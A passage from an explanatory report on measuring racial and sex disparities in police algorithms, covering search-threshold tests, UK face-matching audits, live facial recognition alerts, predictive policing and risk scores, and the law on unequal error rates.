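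The hit rates for Black and white drivers differ by only three percentage points, so the outcome test alone would have suggested a much smaller problem than the threshold test did. In Raleigh, if the threshold test is right, the outcome test identified the wrong group as facing discrimination. Officers there found contraband on 16% of the Black drivers they searched and 13% of the white drivers, which suggests discrimination against white drivers. But the estimated search thresholds were 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which suggests that officers searched Black drivers on less evidence.

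These thresholds are estimates that depend on the model. Each department supplies two figures for each race, a search rate and a hit rate, but the model has three unknowns: the threshold, the average risk and how widely risk varies. To estimate all three, Simoiu and colleagues assume a particular shape for the spread of risk and a common pattern across departments. In their invented example, police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, with hit rates of 39% and 44%. Those figures fit thresholds of 30% for red and 35% for blue, which would mean discrimination against red drivers, but they also fit 30% for red and 25% for blue, which would mean discrimination against blue drivers.

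*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test*, by Gaebler and Goel, requires less modelling. They prove that, under a common assumption about how risk varies, at least one of the two comparisons, of search rates or of hit rates, must be correct, so if they agree, their conclusion is sound. The red and blue example must violate that assumption, but Gaebler and Goel present evidence that it roughly holds in policing. They find widespread discrimination in data on 2.8 million Californian stops. Their method cannot settle the Raleigh case, where the two comparisons disagree.

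In *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops*, Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) collected records of more than 60 million stops by state patrols in 20 states. In the states with enough data on searches, they found evidence, as in North Carolina, of a lower bar for searching Black and Hispanic drivers. They also had to correct the records of race by reclassifying many drivers by name, because Texas officers had recorded only 37% of drivers with typically Hispanic surnames as Hispanic, compared with 79% in Arizona.

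### When people adapt to profiling

The earlier profiling example assumed that police behavior would not change how often members of each group carried illegal weapons. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued in *Against Prediction* (2007) that people respond to profiling, and that it can increase total crime. Extra searches deter some members of the profiled group, while everyone else faces less risk of being searched and may offend more. The effect on total crime depends on which group responds more strongly.

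Suppose a city has 20,000 people in group A and 80,000 in group B, and police can search 10,000 people. At first they search a tenth of each group at random. Then they move 2,000 searches from B to A, because A has the higher rate of illegal weapons.

| | Equal search rates | Profiling group A |
|---|---|---|
| Searches in A and B | 2,000 and 8,000 | 4,000 and 6,000 |
| Share carrying weapons in A and B | 8% and 6% | 7.5% and 6.5% |
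| People carrying weapons | 6,400 | 6,700 |
| Weapons found | 640 | 690 |

The number of people carrying weapons falls by 100 in A and rises by 400 in B. Police nevertheless find 50 more weapons, and their searches still succeed more often in A than in B. Judging by police records, profiling would appear to work, even though 300 more people are carrying weapons.

The argument fails if the profiled group responds as strongly as everyone else, and there is little direct evidence on whether it does. Jabri found that the PredPol patrols significantly reduced arrests of white people for serious violence, and that the effect for Black people was less favourable. Arrest records alone cannot show whether white offenders were easier to deter or officers treated the two groups differently. The second explanation is closer to Jabri's own interpretation.

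### Tasks with an answer to check

Low and Pistaferri (2025), in *Outcome Tests and Screening Errors*, stress that testing for discrimination requires independent data on each person's true status. Evaluators can get such data for some coercive tasks. Whether two photographs show the same person doesn't depend on where police patrol or whom they arrest. Evaluators can therefore recruit volunteers, put some of their faces on a test list and count every false match and every miss, as they did for the Corsight system. Laboratories can check whether a substance is a drug, and border officers can often check whether a passport is genuine. Armies usually have no comparable independent check after a strike, and the attacker may be the one who decides whether the dead were fighters.

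Even a fair test in these cases measures only whether the software matches faces correctly. In live use, police rarely learn about a wanted person whom the camera missed. A correct match also doesn't show that the person should have been on the list. Alvi Choudhury's photograph was there because of an earlier wrongful arrest, which would not be included as an error in any false positive rate for the software.

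## What have audits of police systems found?

The most detailed British test of face-matching software covers the national system that police search with images of unknown suspects.

### One system, two verdicts

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, called a probe, and the software returns the most similar faces. The National Physical Laboratory tested this software, Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan, by searching for 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets among about 180,000 photographs. Nearly all of the photographs were real custody images, and the set had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people and of men and women.

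The detection rate came from 3,513 searches in which the database contained the volunteer's own photograph. In another 3,914 searches the photograph was absent, so any match above the threshold was a false positive.

| Threshold | Detection rate: Asian, Black, white | False positive rate: Asian, Black, white |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.9%, 86.9%, 91.3% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 0.85 | 99.2%, 96.8%, 96.9% | 0.2%, 0.6%, 0% |
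| 0.80 | 99.4%, 99.2%, 98.7% | 4.0%, 5.5%, 0.04% |
| 0.70 | 100%, 99.8%, 99.7% | 43.7%, 51.0%, 11.6% |

At the 0.90 setting, the software has equal false positive rates but misses 13% of Black people and 2% of Asian people. At 0.80, it finds nearly everyone in each group, but false positives are far more common for Asian and Black faces. An auditor who checked only false positives would call 0.90 fair and 0.80 unfair, and one who checked only detection would conclude the opposite. Neither setting satisfies equalized odds, because at each one an error rate differs between groups.

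The stricter settings are clearly better for innocent people. Raising the setting from 0.80 to 0.85 cuts the overall false positive rate from 2.7% to 0.2%, while detection falls only from 99.0% to 97.4%. The laboratory found that the remaining differences in false positives at 0.85 were not statistically significant.

The results by ethnicity alone don't show a large difference between Black women and Black men. At 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. It was 3.0% for Asian women and 5.3% for Asian men, a difference that could be due to chance. Black men therefore had a lower rate than Asian women. The rate also differed by age, at 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

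The white rate of 0.04% has a standard error as large as the rate, as it would if there had been a single false match. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate, nearly 140, is therefore very imprecise. The gap of about five percentage points is more reliable, although the Black rate has a margin of error of about three points either way.

### Who ends up on the list

In these searches, a false match harms someone in the database, not the unknown person in the probe. The two usually belong to the same demographic group, but not always, so the laboratory also counted the returned photographs by demographic group. It then adjusted the results to match the ethnicity and sex of people police arrest. The shares of probes below are calculated from the arrest numbers it used, and the false matches are the top-ranked ones at a threshold of 0.70.

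| Group | Share of probes | Share of false matches |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

Black women have the highest false positive rate per search, but Asian men receive three times as many false matches as Black women because police search for far more Asian men. When the laboratory ran the same number of searches for each group, Black women received 37% of the false matches and white men 4%. It concluded that the choice of whom to search for can affect the outcome more than bias in the software does.

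The real database is also about 105 times as large as the test database. If every additional photograph were an independent chance of a mistake, a false positive rate of 0.04% would grow to about 4%, and one of 5.5% to almost 100%. That calculation probably exaggerates the increase, since some faces are much easier to confuse than others, and the real database has a different demographic mix. But real searches at the same threshold are likely to have higher false positive rates than those measured in the laboratory.

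### How police and ministers responded

Ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024, according to an official answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, and the laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025. The public learned of the results that December. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had heard about the bias only a week earlier. Its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing" in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

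Police chiefs had raised the threshold, then reversed the decision after forces complained. Wilding and Boffey report that the stricter setting had reduced the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%. These figures don't show how many of the lost matches were correct. Some must have been false, but others may have been correct, because CCTV images are often worse than the photographs in the test and tend to get lower similarity scores.

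The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that figure only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where there are large demographic differences in false positives. The department has bought a new algorithm that "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". The old algorithm also had such settings for false positives, so the improvement depends on which threshold police choose and how many correct matches they are willing to lose.

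### What officers do with a match

Police and the Home Office rely on human checks to catch false matches. A trained operator looks at the results, and an investigating officer then reviews any match and looks for other evidence. If together they reject 90% of false matches in every group, 90% fewer innocent people come under suspicion, but the ratio between groups stays the same. If they find it harder to tell apart faces from one group, the ratio changes.

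The government asked HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, to examine how police use the system and whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectors reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026) reports that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and that they had to make further enquiries before acting. In a few cases, officers' reliance on the results led to "inappropriate investigative action". Inspectors also found probe images that were blurred or showed several faces, and custody photographs that police should have deleted.

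Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, adds that police do not always record their use of the system. Without complete records, nobody can work out how often a false match led to an arrest or compare groups. The inspection is therefore good evidence that the safeguards sometimes fail, but it does not provide an error rate for the software and officers together.

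A possible match is also much more common than a useful one. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found evidence of 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches, or 2%. Those 4,006 searches include some of a separate database of child abuse images, so 2% is not the success rate for the 291,341 searches. But if the true rate is close to 2%, most of the lists that officers receive contain only innocent people.

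Kathryn Stone, one of the inspectors, called for a clearer legal framework and stronger national standards. The government had promised an independent watchdog, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), eight days before newspapers reported the inspectors' findings.

### Cameras in the street

Live face recognition systems compare passers-by with a watchlist, usually of a few thousand people. They have improved a great deal since South Wales Police used one at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, where about 2,300 of some 2,470 alerts were wrong, a positive predictive value of 7%.

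Mansfield's 2023 test for the National Physical Laboratory covered a later version of the same supplier's software, NEC's NeoFace, which the Metropolitan Police also uses. At a threshold of 0.60, the software detected 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist, and false positive rates did not differ significantly between ethnic groups or between men and women. At the slightly lower thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, Black volunteers had significantly more false positives than Asian or white volunteers. At 0.64, there were no false positives.

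The Metropolitan Police later used a match threshold of 0.64 in its operations. In the year to September 2025, its cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced about 2,000 alerts, of which ten were false. That is a false positive rate of roughly one in 300,000 and a positive predictive value of about 99.5%. Both figures depend on the force's own judgement of which alerts were false.

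Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. About 13.5% of Londoners are Black, and if the same were true of the people scanned, the chance of eight or more under equal false positive rates would be less than 1 in 200,000. Police may have placed the cameras in areas with more Black residents, but even if 40% of the people scanned were Black, the chance would be only about 1.2%. A watchlist with many Black faces could also cause the imbalance. The figures are therefore reason to suspect unequal error rates, but they don't establish whether the software, the location or the watchlist is responsible.

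These results look different under the two standard measures. Suppose Black people made up a quarter of those scanned and a third of those correctly matched.

| | Black people | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts | 8 | 2 |
| False positive rate | 1 in 97,000 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| Positive predictive value | 98.9% | 99.9% |

The system would badly fail the test of equal false positive rates, because an innocent Black person would be about twelve times as likely to cause a false alert. It would still come close to equal predictive value, because alerts would almost always identify the right person, whatever that person's race.

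More recent deployments have produced similarly few false alerts. The force scanned almost half a million faces with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, and reported "just one false alert". Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the force did not release the full evaluation, so outsiders could not check the claim.

In a five-month trial in 2026, Western Australia Police scanned 1,380,882 faces, made 122 arrests and counted nine incorrect alerts, or about one per 153,000 faces. Bot Mutiny reports that Civil Liberties Australia disputes how police calculate the error rate. The rate is much higher as a share of alerts than as a share of faces. If each arrest followed a separate correct alert, there were at least 131 alerts, and up to 7% of them were wrong. A person reviewed every alert, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology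 and False Arrest* (2026). Totals like these cannot be used to test any fairness criterion, because each criterion requires separate counts for each group.

A force can also pause live deployments of its cameras while it investigates, as Essex Police did after identifying possible risks of inaccuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The regulator's own audits of five forces examined whether they complied with data protection law, according to Muncaster's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (2026), so a force could pass such an audit and still use software with unequal error rates.

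### Choosing whom to scan

Officers in South Wales can also photograph someone with a smartphone and compare the face with custody photographs and other databases. An officer chooses whom to scan before the software compares any faces. In 2025 officers scanned 257 adults and 14 children this way, including two children under ten. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained the figures, which Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026) summarises.

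Ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people scanned, or about 65 people. The apparent size of the disparity depends on the comparison.

| Comparison | Minority share | Scans expected at that share | How much likelier a scan is for minorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local population | 7% | 19 | 4.2 times |
| People arrested | 11% | 30 | 2.6 times |

The first row tests statistical parity. The second allows for the fact that officers may meet more suspects from some groups, but it uses arrests, which police also choose to make. If officers arrest minorities too readily, the second row makes the scans look fairer than they are. The difference from 11% is too large to be due to chance, even with only 271 scans.

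Neither comparison shows how many scans were justified. More than half of the scans were of people suspected of a crime, unlawfully at large or breaching bail. To judge the rest of the disparity, an auditor would need to know how strong the grounds were for each scan, and how often scans in each group identified someone police were looking for. The second figure could mislead for the same reason that hit rates do in traffic searches. Replacing NeoFace with a perfectly accurate algorithm would not change this disparity. The force acknowledged "concerns about disproportionality" and is reviewing its approach.

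### Differences between algorithms

The United States National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compares face recognition algorithms that developers send it. In a 2019 study of demographic effects, it tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, while differences in false negative rates were usually much smaller. When the algorithms compared pairs of photographs, false positive rates tended to be highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia. Many algorithms developed in China did not have high false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data affects these rates.

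More accurate software has not eliminated the gap. CaraComp, citing the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the best system in March 2025 had a false positive rate 358 times as high among women over 65 from West Africa as among men from Eastern Europe between the ages of 35 and 50. This ratio compares two extreme groups out of many, so it exaggerates the disparity a typical person would face. It also doesn't show how common false positives were. If the men's rate were one in ten million, the women's would still be only about one in 28,000.

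NIST found in 2019 that a few algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives when they searched a long list. Unequal error rates are therefore not inevitable in this task, and it is reasonable to expect a police force to look for software that avoids them. In 2023, however, New York State's comptroller criticised the New York Police Department for failing to review NIST's results for its software or decide what level of accuracy was acceptable.

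### Forecasting places

Audits of crime forecasting are less conclusive because they rely on police records. In October 2023, Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu of The Markup, an American news organisation, published an analysis of 23,631 predictions that PredPol had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. The company had by then renamed itself Geolitica. Each prediction specified a type of crime, a place and a police shift. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, so the positive predictive value was below 0.5%. The value was about 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults, and 0.1% for burglaries.

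At such a low success rate, an officer sent to a predicted location would almost never find the predicted crime. That alone does not prove the software was useless. If only 0.1% of randomly chosen places had a relevant crime during a shift, a program that was right 0.4% of the time would be four times better than chance. The misses are unlikely to be crimes that police deterred, because a Plainfield police captain told the journalists that officers had hardly used the predictions. The department stopped paying for the software.

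The Plainfield analysis measured accuracy, not fairness between groups. An earlier investigation by Sankin and colleagues, published with Gizmodo in 2021, compared 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 American jurisdictions with census data. Predictions were generally more common where fewer white people lived, and some poor neighbourhoods received them every day. This pattern violates statistical parity between neighbourhoods. But the journalists had no independent measure of crime, so they could not calculate how many of the extra predictions were wrong.

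A field experiment in Los Angeles had a more favourable result. P. Jeffrey Brantingham, a co-founder of PredPol, and colleagues reported in 2018 that the racial mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between days when officers were randomly assigned maps drawn by the algorithm and days when they were assigned maps drawn by human analysts.

The conclusions are compatible because the journalists compared white neighbourhoods with Black and Latino ones, while the experiment compared the software with human analysts. The experiment could have found no difference even if both the software and the analysts sent too many officers to the same neighbourhoods. It supports the claim that PredPol did not make the racial mix of arrests worse, but not the stronger claim that the patrols were fair.

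In a 2018 paper using data from Indianapolis, PredPol's founders and other researchers estimated that their algorithm could have subjected Latino residents to two to four times as much patrolling as white residents. They described a change that would reduce this disparity but make the algorithm less accurate, though it might still have been more accurate than human forecasts. The company did not add the change to its product.

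In 2019 the Los Angeles police force's inspector general could not determine whether PredPol had reduced crime. The force stopped using the software in 2020, citing its budget. Neither Plainfield nor Los Angeles gave unequal error rates as its reason for stopping.

### Scoring people

Chicago's police tried to predict which individuals would be involved in shootings. In 2013, the first version of their Strategic Subject List named 426 people as being at high risk of being shot or killed, based on their links to earlier victims. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, evaluated that version in 2016.

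Chicago had 405 homicide victims over the following year, three of whom were on the list. These counts lead to very different assessments of the list.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | 3/405 = 0.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 3/426 = 0.7% |
| Share of all Chicagoans killed | about 0.015% |

People on the list were almost 50 times as likely to be killed as the average resident. Yet the list missed more than 99% of victims, and more than 99% of the people on it were not killed that year. RAND also compared them with similar people who were not on the list. Being listed made no clear difference to their chance of becoming a victim, but it was associated with a higher chance of arrest for a shooting. The researchers suggested that officers had used the list to find suspects.

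Chicago presented the list partly as a way to protect people, but its effects seem to have been mostly punitive. Auditors who follow the rule that Saleiro and colleagues propose should therefore focus on the people the list wrongly named.

Later versions scored hundreds of thousands of people from 0 to 500. In 2017 the journalists Yana Kunichoff and Patrick Sier found that 56% of Black men in their twenties in Chicago had a score. Many of those scores were low, so the figure measures how many people the system covered, not how many it flagged. Police ended the program in November 2019. Two months later the city's inspector general criticised it for unreliable scores, poor training, and the use of arrests that had not led to convictions.

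The federal prison system's PATTERN tool gives a clearer example of two criteria in conflict. It estimates the chance that prisoners will reoffend, and those rated minimum or low risk can use credits to leave prison earlier. In a 2021 review for the Justice Department, researchers measured how well the tool ranked people using the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than one who does not. The tool performed reasonably well by that measure in every racial group.

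PATTERN did worse on calibration. It overestimated the risk of general reoffending for Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to white prisoners, and underestimated the risk of violent reoffending for some minority groups. A tool can have a high AUC within each group and still give one group scores that are too high, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding ten points to every Black prisoner's score would leave the AUC for Black prisoners unchanged, but it would stop some of them from qualifying for early release.

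Calibration is the more important test here because a prisoner's eligibility depends on a fixed cut-off. The Justice Department kept the tool but changed the cut-offs, expecting more Black and Hispanic prisoners to qualify. The new cut-offs may reduce the effect of the overestimates, but they do not correct the scores. The review measured risk by new arrests and returns to prison, so heavier policing of some groups may have distorted its results.

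### What a fairness adjustment costs

Police and courts often resist changes like these because they expect them to reduce accuracy. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* estimated this loss for the Broward County defendants by comparing a single risk threshold with rules that detained the same share of people but met a fairness criterion.

| Criterion | Increase in violent crime | Share of detainees who are low-risk |
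|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |

In both cases the court has to release some higher-risk defendants and detain lower-risk ones in their place. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, dispute that this trade-off is unavoidable. They analyze ProPublica's COMPAS data with causal methods, which try to separate the effect of race from other differences between defendants. They find racial bias in the data and report that common prediction models make it worse.

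Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's main argument is that arrests are an unreliable proxy for crime, so a model that gives higher scores to people whom police arrest more readily will predict rearrest better but crime worse. A fairness constraint that removes this difference in scores will then seem to reduce accuracy when accuracy is measured by rearrest, even though the model predicts crime better. They find that fairness constraints need not make predictions of violent crime less accurate, and may improve them.

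This is a good reason to distrust estimates of the trade-off based on arrests for minor offences. It is a weaker objection to the figures above, which concern violent crime, where differences in policing probably distort the records less. The two studies also make different comparisons. The earlier one starts from the best available estimate of each person's risk and shows that any departure from a single threshold must involve a trade-off. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai start from models whose estimates may be biased, and correcting those estimates can improve both fairness and accuracy.

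Their evidence about COMPAS itself is limited. They describe ProPublica's files as its training data, but the files cover people whom the finished tool had already scored. Models trained on those files can show how bias might grow, but not how much of it COMPAS added. They also write that no evidence supports the presumption that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, and that reliable data on who commits crimes does not exist. If the second claim is right, the lack of evidence does not show that the rates are equal, and nobody can calculate from these records whether the adjustment does much harm, little harm or some good.

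## What does the law on policing require of group error rates?

A police system can be lawful even if its error rates differ greatly between groups. American judges mostly ask why officials treated a group differently. British and European judges also look at the effect on the group, whatever the officials intended, but they allow the police to justify that effect.

### Intent and effect in American law

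In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., challenged a written test that they failed about four times as often as white applicants. The Supreme Court held that unequal results alone do not violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, so the applicants had to show that officials meant to discriminate. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Court explained that this means choosing a policy at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. A department therefore does not violate equal protection merely by buying face-matching software that it knows produces more false matches for Black people.

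Equal protection is closer to a rule that a program must not use race as an input than to any criterion based on error rates. But it doesn't match that rule well, because a program can ignore race and still discriminate on purpose, like the bank that scored applicants by neighbourhood to turn Black applicants away.

If officials use race openly, courts apply "strict scrutiny", which requires a compelling purpose and a policy narrowly tailored to it. This is a serious obstacle to some fairness adjustments. Equalising false positive rates in Broward County, for example, would have required separate risk thresholds for Black and white defendants. A court would almost certainly treat those thresholds as a racial classification and would probably strike them down. Switching to software that is more accurate for everyone is much safer legally.

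In 1992 a woman in Oneonta, New York, told police that her attacker was a young Black man with a cut on his hand. Officers tried to question every Black male student at the local college, then stopped more than 200 non-white people in the town. A federal appeals court found no equal protection violation, because the police were following a description that happened to include race. A face-matching search also starts from a particular suspect, so the same reasoning would probably protect it.

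Statistics can still help prove intent. In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), the city defended its street stops by comparing the race of the people stopped with the race of crime suspects. Judge Shira Scheindlin rejected the comparison because nearly nine in ten stops led to no arrest or summons, and she saw no reason to assume that innocent people in an area had the same racial make-up as the crime suspects there. Her reasoning is close to an argument about false positive rates. But the city lost on equal protection because she also found that it had deliberately targeted people by race.

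Federal rules against discriminatory effects used to fill part of the gap. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination by bodies that receive federal money, including many police departments. Justice Department regulations extended the ban to practices with discriminatory effects, though the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals could not sue to enforce them. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop prioritising enforcement of effects-based rules, and in December the Justice Department repealed its own under Title VI. States can still go further, as California did with its Racial Justice Act of 2020, which lets criminal defendants rely on statistical disparities without proving intent to discriminate.

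### Suspicion of a particular person

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Under *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), police may briefly stop someone if specific facts give them reasonable suspicion of a crime. The closest statistical measure to reasonable suspicion is the positive predictive value, which here is the share of people who would turn out to be offenders if officers stopped everyone about whom they knew the same facts.

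Courts refuse to put a number on the suspicion needed for a stop, but when a survey published in 1982 asked federal judges for one, their answers averaged roughly 30%. By that standard, neither of the alerts at the checkpoint described earlier, which were right 8% and 26% of the time, would justify a stop without further evidence. Yet in 1990 the Supreme Court upheld a drink-driving checkpoint in Michigan that led to the arrest of two drivers out of 126. Officers there stopped every car, so they did not need grounds for suspecting any particular driver.

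In *United States v. Brignoni-Ponce* (1975), border agents had stopped a car because its occupants looked Mexican. The Court ruled the stop unlawful but called Mexican appearance "a relevant factor". It cited figures showing that the share of people of Mexican origin who were registered as foreign nationals ranged from 8.5% in New Mexico to 20.4% in California. Those people had registered with the government, so the figures are weak evidence of how many others were in the country illegally.

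The issue arose again in *Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo*. In July 2025 a judge in Los Angeles barred immigration agents from stopping people based solely on their apparent ethnicity, use of Spanish or accented English, location, type of work, or any combination of these. In September the Supreme Court suspended that order while the government appealed, with three justices dissenting. The majority gave no reasons, so its decision does not establish that such stops are lawful.

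Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the suspension, wrote that ethnicity alone could not justify a stop but could count alongside other factors. He also cited an estimate that about 2 million of the region's 20 million people were there illegally. (In another case that December, he wrote that agents must not base immigration stops inside the country on race or ethnicity.) The table combines the estimate he cited with invented figures for how many people look Latino and speak Spanish.

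| | Have both traits | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| In the country illegally | 1.6 million | 0.4 million |
| In the country legally | 7.2 million | 10.8 million |

The traits raise the chance that someone is there illegally from 10% to 18%, so they are statistically relevant evidence. But a program that flagged everyone with both traits would have a false positive rate of 100% among legal residents who have them and zero among other legal residents. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the government's factors would expose a large number of law-abiding Latinos to stops.

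Reasonable suspicion tests the evidence against one person, so it does not limit how much the rate of mistaken stops can differ between groups. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court said that complaints about selective enforcement belong under equal protection, which requires proof of discriminatory intent. A large gap in false positive rates can therefore violate neither doctrine.

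### Indirect discrimination in Britain

Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a public body can discriminate without intending to. It discriminates indirectly if it applies the same practice to everyone, the practice puts people of a particular race, sex or other protected group at a disadvantage, and the body cannot show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority civil servants passed a promotion test at about 40% of the white rate, and nobody could explain why. The Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the disparity. The ruling helps people who challenge software that produces a disparity its developers cannot explain.

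Comparing pass rates resembles a test of statistical parity, but the Act does not specify which rate to compare. For innocent people who walk past a police camera, the obvious disadvantage is a mistaken stop, which suggests comparing false positive rates. The police can still try to justify a difference in these rates. They generally cannot justify setting different thresholds by race, because that would be direct discrimination, for which the Act allows only narrow exceptions.

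Most people affected by a police algorithm cannot test it. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, ask who should have to do so, a question that came up in the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020). Edward Bridges challenged South Wales Police's use of live face recognition in Cardiff. He argued that the force had breached the public sector equality duty by never properly checking the software for bias, but he did not claim that the software was biased. The duty requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination.

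The force relied on an officer's review of 290 alerts, from which he concluded that he had seen no bias.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 64 | 18 |
| False alerts | 124 | 84 |
| Positive predictive value | 34% | 18% |

The figures don't support his conclusion very well. An alert was about half as likely to be right for a woman as for a man, although many of the false alerts for women involved just two faces on the watchlist. If the cameras scanned equal numbers of men and women, innocent men were about one and a half times as likely as innocent women to cause a false alert. Women would then be worse off by predictive value and men by false positive rate. The figures on ethnicity were even less useful, since only about five of the 290 alerts involved someone the officer did not classify as "white north European".

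The judges rejected the review because nobody knew the race or sex of everyone scanned, so it lacked the denominator needed to calculate each group's false positive rate. The force could not have known, because it deleted the data of people who caused no alert to protect their privacy. A test with volunteers, like the one Mansfield later ran on the same supplier's software, avoids this problem.

The Court of Appeal also held that having officers check each match did not satisfy the duty, partly because people make identification mistakes too. The force could not excuse itself by saying that the supplier kept its training data secret. It lost because it had not done all it reasonably could to find out whether the software had an "unacceptable bias".

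The judges did not say how much bias is unacceptable. They described the duty as one of process and not outcome, so a force could investigate thoroughly, find a disparity and still comply. The duty may not require statistics in every setting. In February 2026 the Home Secretary defeated a claim that the duty required "statistical monitoring" of the accommodation of LGBT+ asylum seekers, according to 1COR's *David Manknell KC and Edward Waldegrave in successful defence* (2026).

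The next major challenge to live face recognition did not test the point. In February 2024 a Metropolitan Police camera near London Bridge misidentified Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, as his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, who runs Big Brother Watch, argued that the force's policy left officers too much discretion over where and against whom to use the cameras. The High Court dismissed the claim in April 2026 (*Press Summary*, 2026).

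The claimants did not rely on the equality duty or argue that the policy was disproportionate. According to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*, the High Court called the risk of race discrimination "no more than faintly asserted". The court also excluded expert reports on the reach and effectiveness of the cameras, because the only question was whether the policy was clear enough to be lawful. The ruling is therefore weak evidence about whether unequal error rates are lawful. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the claimants were set to appeal.

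Parliament may soon go further. In November 2026 the Home Office promised a law requiring independent testing of police technologies for bias by age, gender and race. Under the proposal, a new watchdog could seek an injunction against forces that break the rules. But the announcement did not define bias. Two weeks later, the Police Reform Bill was still not before Parliament, and the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), from the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, asked how technical standards would emerge and how necessity and proportionality would be measured.

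### Human-rights proportionality

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain and most other European countries, protects private life. A state that interferes with this right must meet several conditions, some of which have a rough statistical counterpart.

1. The interference must have a basis in law that is clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. Thompson and Carlo's case was about this condition, which has nothing to do with error rates.
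2. It must serve a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime.
3. It must be suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve the aim. At a minimum, people the software flags should be likelier than others to be the ones police want, so its likelihood ratio must be above 1. Even Chicago's list of potential shooting victims would pass.
4. It must be necessary, so police should not use it if something less intrusive would work nearly as well.
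5. It must strike a fair balance between the benefit to the public and the harm to the people affected.

The necessity test can be demanding. Suppose police raised the Police National Database threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. The National Physical Laboratory's results suggest they would lose 16 correct matches and avoid 25 searches with false matches, across 1,000 searches for people in the database and 1,000 for people who are not. On these figures, it is hard to see why the lower setting is necessary. Police could reply that they would lose more correct matches with real CCTV images, but they would need evidence of how many.

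Balancing is less mathematical. In *Bridges*, the judges refused to treat a trivial intrusion on one person's privacy as weightier just because thousands of others experienced it too. That is reasonable when the system scans a face and then deletes the data, but less so for false matches, because each one can lead to a stop or an arrest, and the number of people harmed surely matters.

A measure can pass all these tests for the population as a whole and still burden one group more. Article 14 of the Convention forbids discrimination in how people enjoy their other Convention rights, and claimants can use statistics to establish a case under it. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights relied partly on figures from Ostrava, where about half of Roma pupils attended special schools, compared with 1.8% of other pupils. These figures compare selection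 rates, as statistical parity does. Once claimants show such a disparity, the state has to justify it.

But statistics are not essential, as *Wa Baile v. Switzerland* (2024) shows. In 2015 police stopped Mohamed Wa Baile, a Black Swiss citizen, at Zurich's main station on his way to work. He refused to identify himself, and the authorities fined him 100 francs. The officer said he had become suspicious because Wa Baile looked away and tried to avoid him. A Zurich court later found this was not a sufficient reason for the check, but it did not decide whether race was the real reason.

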